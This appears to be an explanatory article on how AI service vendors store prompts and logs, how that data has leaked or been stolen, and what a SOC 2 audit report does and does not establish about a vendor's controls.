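# Stored prompts and logs at AI service vendors, and how much assurance a SOC 2 report gives

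## How AI services store prompts and logs, and how that material gets out

Most organisations that use AI send requests over the internet to a company that runs the models, or to a software vendor that passes the requests on to such a company. Each request contains a prompt, which is the text that goes into the model, including attached files and anything that software looks up and adds. The companies that handle these requests keep records of them, called logs, and many also keep the prompts and replies. A vendor's retention period is how long it keeps customer content after answering.

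Vendors have ordinary reasons to keep prompts and logs. Users want to reopen old conversations, and engineers need to see a failed request to explain it. Vendors also check prompts and replies for prohibited or dangerous use, which is called abuse monitoring. But a stored prompt can contain an unpublished result, a student's medical note or a password, and the customer who sent it can rarely inspect the systems that store it. Many customers instead ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant follows the standards of the American Institute of CPAs to give an opinion on a service company's controls (its rules, procedures and technical measures). Vendors often advertise the report as a certification, and security specialists disagree about how much assurance it gives customers.

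### The path of one prompt

Suppose a university keeps its committee papers in a SaaS (software as a service) tool, which the vendor runs and customers use through a browser. The tool has an AI assistant, and an administrator asks it which complaints in a research misconduct inquiry are still unresolved.

Her question first reaches the vendor's application, which saves it in her chat history and may also write it to an error or debugging log. Programmers looking for a fault like to log the whole request, because any character in it could have caused the problem. In 2025 the security news site Cybernews found that Vyro AI, a maker of chat and image apps, had left a log server open to the internet. The server was leaking 116GB of logs from three apps, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. The logs covered only two to seven days, as Daily Security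 Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* explains, but they included raw prompts and bearer tokens, which let anyone who holds them act as a logged-in user. Someone could use a token from yesterday's log to open a chat history that went back much further than the logs.

Many vendors also copy their logs into a monitoring tool, where engineers watch for errors and delays. Another company often runs that tool, so a copy of the administrator's question may leave the vendor before any AI model processes it.

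The model needs the minutes to answer the question. Notion, whose workspace software includes an assistant of this kind, describes how its software finds the relevant pages. It turns every page in a workspace into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so pages on similar topics have similar embeddings. It stores the embeddings in a vector database, a search index for such numbers, currently supplied by a company named Turbopuffer. When a user asks a question, the software makes an embedding of it, finds the pages with the closest embeddings, ranks them, and sends the best ones to the model along with the question. So although the administrator typed only a dozen words, the prompt sent outside the organization includes the minutes of the inquiry.

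The index was also there before she asked anything, and it can leak separately. In 2024 the security firm Legit Security found hundreds of AI servers and vector databases that anyone could read, with emails, financial records and API keys among the contents, according to OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024). (An API key is a password that one program uses to log in to another.)

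The request then goes to the gateway, a single entry point that forwards each request to whichever model the vendor has picked. A gateway may keep its own log for billing, and it may keep a cache, a temporary copy that avoids computing the same thing twice. Caches can expose one customer's data to another. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library that ChatGPT used showed some people the titles of other people's chats. Some vendors build their own gateway, and others buy the service from a company such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to a large pool of inference providers. These providers run models, often ones they did not create, on their own or rented hardware.

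Encryption protects the prompt while it travels between two of these computers, but each computer decrypts it to process it, so every hop can read the entire prompt and reply. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) takes this point from research by the security company Dragos. Dragos tried to map the hops by including in each test request a link to an image on its own server, which revealed the address of any system that fetched the image. Using this and similar methods, it traced about two thousand routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

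The model provider may store a prompt in at least two places. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, reviewed the terms of several major providers for a guide to AI tools. It found that providers typically keep the data a model processes for 30 days, unless the customer gets approval for something stricter. They are also likely to keep a second store for abuse monitoring, again often for 30 days, which can remain even if the customer has switched off the first. If the SaaS vendor runs a big job overnight, it creates a third store by uploading a batch file of perhaps thousands of prompts. That file and the results file can stay in the provider's storage until they expire or somebody deletes them.

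The reply travels back along the same route, and any log that recorded the prompt can record the reply too. If the answer is wrong, the administrator may paste the exchange into a support ticket, which puts a copy in a help-desk system. She may also create a share link to show the exchange to a colleague. In July 2026, shared chats from Anthropic's Claude appeared in Google search results, some containing private keys and login details, according to OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026). The vendor also makes backups, and data deleted from the live system usually stays in them until they expire. Deletion is slow even without backups. Notion lets customers restore a deleted page for 30 days and allows itself up to 60 days to remove the embeddings.

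Few services keep all of these copies, but chat history is the only one a customer can already see, so asking only about it leaves out any others the service keeps.

### Stored, trained on, read, received

Privacy pages and sales calls tend to mix up four questions: whether anyone stores the content and for how long, whether anyone trains a model on it, who can read it, and which companies receive it. Answering one doesn't answer the others. The most common mistake is to take "we do not train on your data" to mean "we do not keep your data".

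Notion, for example, applies the same training rule to every customer, but its storage rules depend on the plan. By default, neither Notion nor its AI providers may train on customer data, and Notion's contracts with the providers include that restriction. For Enterprise customers, most models come with zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts or replies once the provider has processed the request. The few models without ZDR stay off until the workspace owner turns them on. On the Free, Plus and Business plans, the AI provider keeps the data for up to 30 days.

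OpenRouter also has separate controls for training and retention. A customer who turns off training in the account settings avoids providers that train on prompts, but their prompts may still go to providers that store them. Excluding those providers requires changing a different setting, which allows data collection by default.

The people who can read a prompt include the vendor's engineers when they debug, support staff when they answer a ticket, and human moderators, who the IARDC warns may review abuse-monitoring logs. The IARDC also points out that an organisation buying direct from a model provider can negotiate retention, but one buying an application built on another company's model cannot, because the application vendor controls that setting. The university in the example has to ask its SaaS vendor what retention terms it has arranged, and then either take the vendor's word or find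 a way to check.

Companies that receive and handle customer data on a vendor's behalf are called subprocessors. Notion publishes a list of its subprocessors and warns that the list changes over time.

Even with a firm ZDR commitment, a vendor can end up storing part of a request. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, disclosed in November 2026 that its security monitoring had pulled web links out of some requests, including some that customers had marked as ZDR, saved the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The anoni.net community reports that MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem, deleted the links, and found no sign that the rest of any prompt had reached outsiders. This is MiniMax's own account of its own logs. Even if it is accurate, the links alone could expose documents, because many document-sharing links work for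 anyone who has them.

### Content, metadata and agent traces

Some logs hold content (the prompt and the reply), while others hold only metadata, such as when the request came, how large it was and which account sent it. Vendors are often more willing to keep and share metadata than content, and metadata also gets out by routes that don't involve prompts.

OpenAI had user data exposed through Mixpanel, an analytics company it used to study how people moved around the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data could include names, email addresses, rough location, browser and operating system,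 referring websites, and user and organisation identifiers. It did not include prompts, replies, passwords, API keys or records of API usage. In December OpenAI clarified that the incident also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, including people who had submitted help-centre tickets.

This leak was very mild for an AI company, but OpenAI still warned its customers to expect phishing, because someone who knows a researcher's name, email address and account identifier can write a very convincing message about her OpenAI account. Even a laboratory with the strictest terms for its prompts could have been in that dataset, because such terms do not cover web analytics. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its vendors.

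Agent traces are at the other end of the scale. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and reading the results, and its trace is a step-by-step record of that work. In a chat, the user decides what to paste, but an agent sent to fix a laboratory's data pipeline may open the configuration file on its own initiative. If the file contains the database password, the password goes into the next prompt and into the trace, perhaps without anyone noticing. Agents also leave material outside their traces. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that a firm called Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology companies that AI agents had put in public code repositories, some of them showing customer records and unreleased features.

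Passwords in old records often still work because people haven't changed them. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials. These were published datasets, not vendors' logs, so the figure doesn't give a rate for agent traces, but it shows that many credentials still work even in data people chose to publish. A thief may therefore prefer an agent trace to a chat, because the trace may contain credentials for other systems. In October 2026, attackers took traces and other data from Fireworks AI, an inference provider.

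### Theft and misconfiguration

Stored prompts and logs leave a vendor's control in four ways: someone steals them or finds them unsecured, the vendor uses them for a new purpose, a court or agency compels the vendor to hand them over, or the vendor passes them to another company.

The first route accounts for most of the public cases, and in many of them nobody had to break in. In October 2026 Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a middleman that sells access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left a Microsoft Azure storage bucket open to the public. The bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). Each log recorded the prompt, the reply, the model, the time and the cost. Some contained dates of birth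 and home addresses. More than 26,000 ZIP archives held conversation summaries and users' attached files, and other documents looked like uploads for private analysis.

Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer had hired 302.ai as an intermediary to the model providers, and 302.ai kept the conversations in an open storage bucket. The people who wrote to the chatbot had presumably never heard of 302.ai. The model providers themselves had no breach.

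302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the data, but an outside researcher would have difficulty finding such evidence, so this provides only limited reassurance.

Similar mistakes have exposed chats held by app makers and model developers. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes Chat & Ask AI as a "wrapper", an app that puts its own screen in front of other companies' models. A researcher who goes by Harry said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million of its users because the developer had misconfigured Google Firebase, a ready-made storage service for apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that he extracted and analysed a sample of a million messages. The developer fixed the fault within hours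 of hearing from him in January 2026. Harry then built a scanner and found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer, left users' chat histories exposed in January 2025.

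Deliberate theft is harder to see, and the best evidence for it comes from the Dragos project. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes how his team at Dragos seeded about two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake secrets such as a working Amazon cloud key that opens an empty account. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt they had read. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between July and November 2026 the team found thieves inside three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. They tested some of the keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts.

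Dragos sells security products and has not named the three providers, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a stranger to log in with a key that existed only in a single prompt. The evidence on where the theft took place is weaker. Some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, and Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If that is right, retention settings could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider could decide whether to keep them.

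A shorter retention period reduces the number of stored prompts an intruder can copy, but not the number of new ones he can copy as they arrive. If an institution sends 10,000 prompts a day and the vendor keeps each for 30 days, the vendor holds 300,000 at any time after the first 30 days. Someone who copies the store once, as any visitor to 302.ai's bucket could have done, gets all of them. An intruder who stays for D days and also copies new traffic gets 10,000 × (R + D) prompts, where R is the retention period in days.

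| Retention | Records in a single copy of the store | Records if the intruder stays 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 310,000 |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 year | 3,650,000 | 3,950,000 |

Short retention strongly limits what leaks in a single copy of the stored data, such as one taken from an open storage bucket. Cutting retention from a year to 30 days removes more than nine-tenths of that exposure, and cutting it from 30 days to nothing removes practically all the rest. It is a weak defence against an intruder who stays and collects new material as it arrives. Over a month, that intruder would still get half as much with no retention as with 30-day retention.

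### New purposes, legal orders and onward sharing

Even if a prompt never leaks, a vendor can misuse it by training a model on it, mining it for product ideas, or letting staff look through it. Dragos planted links in test prompts and, from July to October 2026, observed the systems of one Chinese AI laboratory, which it has not named, opening the links in over half of the prompts that reached the laboratory's models. Among prompts marked as ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, according to KBY Technologies. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. It is less certain why people opened the link, as they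 may have been staff investigating Dragos's complaint.

A court can order a vendor to produce records, but the vendor can produce only those it still holds. A court can also override a vendor's retention period by ordering it to keep records. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted.

Onward sharing is the hardest route for customers to see. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that end users may lack both the contractual leverage and the technical visibility to check companies further up the chain, while each supplier can reasonably reply that it is only one link. After the Dragos findings, OpenRouter did some of this checking for its customers. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that OpenRouter had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints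 (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter is now testing network paths to find providers that quietly forward requests to third parties.

Dragos found an open marketplace that sends requests to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. A reseller who turns on logging can read and keep everything that passes through. Some of the resellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on a home broadband line in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the login of Dragos's test server. Dragos also found that a router, a gateway like OpenRouter's, was sending some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them. The operator told Dragos that it had stopped.

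## What a SOC 2 audit tests and what the report says

A university buying an AI tool can't plant two million test prompts as Dragos did, so it usually relies on a SOC 2 audit. A licensed accounting firm carries out the audit using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The vendor pays for the audit, chooses which of its services the auditor examines, and writes its own controls, so auditors may have tested very different things at two vendors with SOC 2 reports.

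SOC 2 grew out of SAS 70, an older standard with a narrower purpose. When a company hires another firm to run its payroll, the company's financial auditor needs to know whether the payroll figures are reliable. Under SAS 70, one auditor examined the payroll firm's controls, and the auditors of all its clients could use the result. As businesses moved their data to outside hosts, vendors began to show customers SAS 70 reports as proof of security, which the standard was never meant to provide. Around 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with two kinds of report, SOC 1 for controls that affect customers' financial statements and SOC 2 for security and related matters. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, presented SOC 2 as a way for organisations to oversee the firms they outsource to and as an opportunity for accountants to expand their services.

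### How the audit works

The company first decides which system the auditor will examine. A system here means a service together with the software, people, procedures and data behind it. An AI company might include the API through which customers' programs send requests, but leave out its chat app or a feature it launched last month. The auditor's opinion covers only what the company included.

Next the company chooses which of five categories the audit will cover. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria for each. Security is about keeping unauthorized people out of the systems and information. Availability is about whether customers can use the service, and processing integrity is about whether it processes data completely and accurately. Confidentiality covers any information the company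 has to restrict, such as trade secrets, while privacy covers only personal information.

Security is the only category that is compulsory in practice. Its 33 "common criteria" also form the base of the other four categories, so every audit includes them. Confidentiality adds two criteria and privacy adds 18. According to *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), by the audit firm Tevora, whether a company includes the optional categories depends on its services, its commitments and what its customers need.

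The company then writes its own controls, since a criterion describes a result and leaves the method to the company. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 audit, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. The company can make these commitments in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. The auditor therefore largely measures a company against its own promises. One vendor may promise to delete prompts after a day and another after five years, and both can meet the same criterion.

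The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, which are features that a good set of controls usually has. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not cover every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion.

The auditor tests the controls. Suppose that under the company's rules, it must close a departing employee's account within one working day. The auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the year, picks some names, and compares each leaving date with the date the account closed. For a control that software carries out, such as a rule that deletes old files, the auditor may look at the setting and check one example, reasoning that software does the same thing every time unless somebody changes it. Auditors also interview staff, watch them work and read documents. They don't usually try to break into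 the system. If the company's controls include a yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists attack the system to find weaknesses, the auditor typically checks that the test took place and that the company dealt with the findings.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and describes the tests and their results. A vendor could write a sound rule on closing accounts, get a clean Type 1 report the same week, and never follow the rule. A Type 2 audit has a fair chance of detecting this failure.

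A SOC 3 report gives an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests. Vendors can publish it freely, but they normally share a SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement.

In all of these reports, the auditor gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The opinion covers controls, and the AICPA states that accountants generally do not use these criteria to report on whether a company complied with its contracts or the law, which would be a separate engagement under a different standard. If a customer's contract forbids the vendor to store prompts, a clean SOC 2 opinion is therefore not a finding that the vendor complied.

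### The report, part by part

Most Type 2 reports have four main parts and an optional fifth, though the order varies.

The auditor's opinion is usually only a few pages long. Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) illustrates what it covers: whether the company described its system fairly and whether the controls were suitable and, in Type 2, effective. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the auditor found no material problem, meaning none serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. A qualified opinion is favourable except for a material problem that the auditor names. An adverse opinion means the problems were material and so widespread that the reader should not rely on the controls or the description. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because there was not enough evidence to form one, for example if the company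 can't produce its records for half the period.

Management's assertion is a short signed statement from the company that its description is accurate and that its controls met the criteria. It makes management formally responsible for those claims, and the auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

The system description is longer and contains most of what a customer needs to know about scope. It should explain what the service does, what it runs on, which commitments the company has made and which controls it relies on. The company is responsible for this document, but Linford & Co, an audit firm, acknowledges that the auditor often drafts it for the company to review. In those cases, the auditor is partly judging its own work when it gives an opinion on whether the description is fair.

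Nine criteria govern the description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) describes two that were new for audit periods ending after 15 December 2018, which require companies to disclose their principal commitments to customers and certain security incidents. Principal commitments are those that apply to customers broadly, so a university that negotiated its own zero data retention terms may find nothing about them in the report. Companies have to disclose only incidents that resulted from a failed control or seriously prevented them from keeping their commitments. They also can't disclose incidents they never noticed, and the three providers where Dragos found thieves did not know about the incidents.

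The description also lists the other companies the service depends on. The AICPA calls such a company a subservice organisation if the vendor needs that company's controls to keep its own promises. The vendor can include those controls in the audit, but only if the subservice organisation cooperates with the vendor's auditor, and large cloud companies rarely do this for one customer. Most vendors use a carve-out, in which they name the subservice organisation and list the kinds of control they expect it to have, but the auditor does not test those controls. If the university's SaaS vendor sends prompts to an inference provider and carves that provider out, the auditor may have examined the chat history thoroughly without looking at the company that runs the model.

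The customer is responsible for some controls. A vendor can restrict its service to authorised accounts, but only the university knows which of its administrators have left. The report lists these duties under "complementary user entity controls", where "user entity" is the accountants' term for a customer. They typically include closing the accounts of people who leave, protecting API keys and choosing the right settings. If the customer has to switch on short retention, a customer who leaves it off doesn't benefit from it, even if the vendor's control is sound.

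The tests and results follow the description. For each control, the auditor describes the test and its result, which is usually "no exceptions noted". An exception is a case in which the control did not work as described. Exceptions do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. The auditor considers how serious the failure was and whether other controls made up for it, so a report with a clean opinion can contain several exceptions. In a Type 1 report, this part generally lists the controls without results on whether they worked, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Report Example*.

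The optional last part of the report contains management's replies to the exceptions and any plans to fix them. The auditor gives no opinion on this part, so if the company writes there that nobody misused an account it forgot to close, the reader has only the company's word for it.

A SOC 2 report goes out of date. If the audit period ends on 30 September, the auditor may sign the report in November, and a customer may read it the following July, after nine months that nobody has audited. Vendors often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, which no auditor checks, in which management states that it knows of no significant change to its controls. If the next audit period doesn't start until 1 January, no report will ever cover October to December.

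### The criteria that apply to stored prompts

None of the current criteria mentions prompts. Several cover them anyway, because a stored prompt is customer information like any other.

| Criteria | What they require | Bearing on stored prompts | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.2, CC6.3 | Grant, change and remove staff access as roles change | Which engineers and support staff can open logs | Security |
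| CC6.6 | Protect systems against outside threats | Whether a stranger can reach a log server or storage bucket | Security |
| CC6.7 | Restrict the movement of information | Copies in monitoring tools and other outside systems | Security |
| CC7.1, CC7.2 | Look for risky changes in configuration and unusual activity | Noticing that a bucket has become public or that somebody is copying logs | Security |
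| CC9.2 | Assess and manage risks from vendors and partners | Model providers, gateways and hosts | Security |
| C1.1, C1.2 | Identify confidential information, maintain it and dispose of it | How long prompts stay, and whether the vendor deletes them on time | Confidentiality |
| P4.1 to P4.3 | Limit the use and retention of personal information, and dispose of it securely | New uses of prompts that contain personal information, and their deletion | Privacy |

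The security category covers much of the risk to stored prompts and logs. CC6.6 and CC7.1, for example, are meant to prevent faults like the open storage bucket at 302.ai. CC9.2 applies even when a vendor carves out its model provider, so the auditor should test how the vendor checks on that provider. In that test, the auditor may do no more than confirm that someone at the vendor read the provider's own SOC 2 report.

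The largest gap in a security-only audit is deletion. The nearest security criterion, CC6.5, covers physical equipment and requires a company to make the data on an old disk unreadable before it stops protecting the disk. An auditor could confirm that the vendor destroys its old disks properly without checking whether it deletes prompts from disks still in use. The criteria for deleting the information itself are in the confidentiality and privacy categories.

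A vendor's website might promise to delete all prompts after 30 days. The AICPA counts such a promise as a commitment, but an auditor will not necessarily test it. A SOC 2 audit has to cover deletion only if the prompts are stored within the system the company described and the company chose to include the confidentiality category, or privacy if the prompts contain personal information. A company could volunteer a deletion control in a security-only audit, and some probably do.

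The confidentiality category covers only information that the company has *designated* as confidential. The AICPA treats information as confidential when its holder has to limit access, use and retention, for example because of a contract. Customers' prompts will often qualify. But a vendor might classify its chat history as confidential customer data and its debugging logs as technical data, even though both contain the same prompt. The auditor might then test deletion only in the chat history. Anyone relying on the test needs to know which data stores it covered.

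For audits that include confidentiality, the AICPA also adds two points of focus to CC9.2 on vendors, including subprocessors: the company obtains confidentiality commitments from them that are consistent with its own, and it periodically assesses whether they comply. For a service that passes every prompt to another company, these may matter as much as the deletion criterion.

Privacy is broader than confidentiality in that it restricts how information is used, but it covers only personal information. P4.1 limits that use to the purposes the company has identified, so it bears on a vendor that wants to train a model on customers' prompts. It would apply to a student's medical note but not to an unpublished proof, which may be confidential but isn't personal.

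These criteria are older than most of the services auditors now apply them to. The AICPA issued the draft of them in September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). A revision in autumn 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, changed the points of focus but not the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*.

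The AICPA is now revising the 2017 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that an October 2026 draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others. New points of focus would address AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), the disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. They would not address how long a vendor keeps prompts, and if points of focus remain optional, a company could still pass without covering each of them. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Companies may adopt them earlier, but customers will probably still receive reports under the 2017 criteria in 2028.

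In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for the system description, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification, separate from SOC 2, that reviews the business risks of AI systems and agents.

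### How much a sample can show

An auditor usually checks only a sample of the times people carried out a control. For something that happens hundreds of times a year, such as closing accounts, 25 is a common sample size. If all 25 are fine, the auditor reports no exceptions, even though the control may have failed at other times.

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of all cases in the period in which the control failed. If the auditor picks cases at random, each one has a probability of 1 − p of being fine, and the probability that all n of them are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

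p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 25, p is about 0.113, so after a sample with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At any higher rate, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. An auditor would need 59 results with no failures to get the limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to get it below 1 per cent.

The 11 per cent is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may well be zero. A perfect sample is good evidence that a control exists and that people generally follow it, because a control that failed half the time would pass all 25 checks only about once in 34 million attempts. The sample is much less likely to reveal occasional failures. A control that fails 2 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of passing all 25 checks.

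The formula applies only if auditors select items at random from a complete list, and neither condition is certain. Auditing standards also allow auditors to choose items by judgement. The company usually supplies the list, and auditors are supposed to check that it is complete. But if the personnel department never recorded a contractor's departure, the contractor's account will not be on the list, and auditors can't find it by taking a larger sample.

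The formula also gives every failure the same weight, which works better for account removals than for storage. Suppose a bucket of stored prompts is open to the public for one day in the year, and the auditor checks its setting on 25 days chosen at random. The auditor has a 25 in 365 chance, or about 7 per cent, of picking the bad day. The control worked 99.7 per cent of the time over the year, but one day is long enough for somebody to copy the whole bucket. A company is more likely to catch this with software that checks the setting continuously, and the auditor can test whether that software was running and whether anybody answered its alerts.

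### An invented report

Northmere is an imaginary inference provider. A sociology laboratory wants to use its batch service to code several thousand interview transcripts overnight. Northmere promises on its website to delete batch files after 30 days. When the laboratory asks about security, Northmere sends a Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion.

The report covers the "Northmere Real-Time API" under the security category, from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The system description covers the API, the customer account database and the servers that hold request logs, but doesn't mention the separate storage for batch files and their results. Northmere rents its computers from a cloud company, whose controls are excluded from the report. Customers are responsible for protecting their API keys and closing the accounts of people who leave their organizations.

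The auditor found one exception. Northmere's rule is to close a departing worker's account within one working day. The auditor tested 25 of the 400 departures in the period. Northmere had closed 24 of the accounts on time, but a remote contractor's account stayed open for 19 days. Management replies that somebody sent the request to the wrong queue, that nobody used the account in those 19 days, and that contractors' accounts now close automatically. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* explains that the 2022 points of focus address this risk and that companies should immediately restrict access when they terminate a remote employee.

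One failure in 25 is 4 per cent of the sample. To find the upper limit, take the probability of seeing no failures or one failure and again set it to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)²⁵ + 25p(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

If the selection was random, as many as 70 of the 400 accounts, or about 17.6 per cent, could have stayed open too long. The harm depends heavily on whose accounts they were. A forgotten account in the sales department may give access only to a customer list, while a forgotten engineer's account may give access to the request logs.

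From this report, the laboratory may conclude that:

- An accounting firm examined the security of the real-time API over a full year and found no material problem.
- Northmere has a working process for closing accounts, which sometimes fails.
- The auditor was satisfied with how Northmere manages the risks from its suppliers, including the cloud company, because CC9.2 is one of the security criteria.

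It may not conclude that:

- Northmere deletes batch files after 30 days. The batch storage is outside the system, and the audit did not include confidentiality or privacy.
- Northmere deletes prompts from the real-time API on schedule. Those logs are inside the system, but a security-only audit need not test their deletion.
- Strangers can't reach the batch storage. The two services may share some controls, such as the rules for staff accounts, but nobody tested the storage itself.
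- The cloud company's own controls worked.
- Nobody opened the contractor's account during the 19 days. The only evidence is management's reply, which the auditor gave no opinion on.
- Nobody stole any prompts during the year. The auditor gave an opinion on controls, and Northmere may have missed a theft.
- The controls still work today. The period ended on 30 September.

Northmere may keep its promise and delete every batch file on the thirtieth day. The laboratory has a genuine report with a clean opinion, but no evidence either way about the one service it plans to use. People who value SOC 2 could cite this example because the report makes its limits plain to anyone who reads it, while people who dismiss SOC 2 could cite it because many customers see only the badge on the website.

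### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

Some vendors offer an ISO certificate instead of, or alongside, a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, serves a similar purpose for organisations that develop or use AI. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that passing an ISO 27001 audit earns a company a certificate, whereas a SOC 2 audit produces a report. The ISO auditor checks that the company has a management system for assessing its risks, choosing controls to deal with them, reviewing how those controls are working and correcting problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A customer usually sees only a page or two stating the scope, with no details of individual tests or exceptions. The customer can ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's reference controls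 and gives the company's reasons for leaving any out. Since 2022 those controls have included the deletion of information, so the statement shows whether the company adopted that control but not how well it works. ISO 42001 covers subjects that SOC 2 hardly addresses, such as assessing how an AI system affects people, but a certificate is weak evidence that a vendor deletes prompts on time. As with SOC 2, the company chooses the scope under both ISO standards, so Northmere could leave its batch storage out of an ISO certificate as it did with its SOC 2 report.

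## The case that a SOC 2 report is meaningful assurance

Most public defenders of SOC 2 either write its standards or perform the audits, so they have money at stake. They also know what a good audit involves, and some harshly criticize bad ones. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, made the main argument in April 2026 in the Journal of Accountancy's podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She said a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit, because a licensed accountant must test the controls under professional standards before signing. She objects to the word "certification" because it implies that every company with the badge passed the same test.

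Many buyers seem to consider a SOC 2 report meaningful assurance. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that large companies increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits when they choose vendors. Some of them, however, may only want a document to put on file.

### An auditor with a licence to lose

An accountant who signs a SOC 2 opinion without doing the work can lose the right to practise and may also face a lawsuit, while a vendor's sales team risks little by calling its security excellent. Pawlicki points out that state law reserves these engagements for licensed CPAs (certified public accountants), who must be independent of the client and competent in the subject. Sean Linton, a partner at the audit firm EisnerAmper who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, warns in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that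 an accountant can be liable for false claims that somebody else makes on the accountant's behalf. A software company that promises its customers a clean report could expose the auditor it recommends to that liability.

These threats work only if somebody carries them out. The vendor hires the auditor, so the vendor's customers usually have no contract with the audit firm. In many US states, that makes it hard for customers to sue the firm over careless work.

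The comparison with financial audits may also become weaker. An AICPA ethics committee has proposed new independence rules for accounting firms with outside investors that would be stricter for financial audits than for other assurance work, including SOC 2. NASBA (2026), the association of state accountancy boards, objected in April that the difference implies some assurance services need less independence than others.

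### Evidence from months of records

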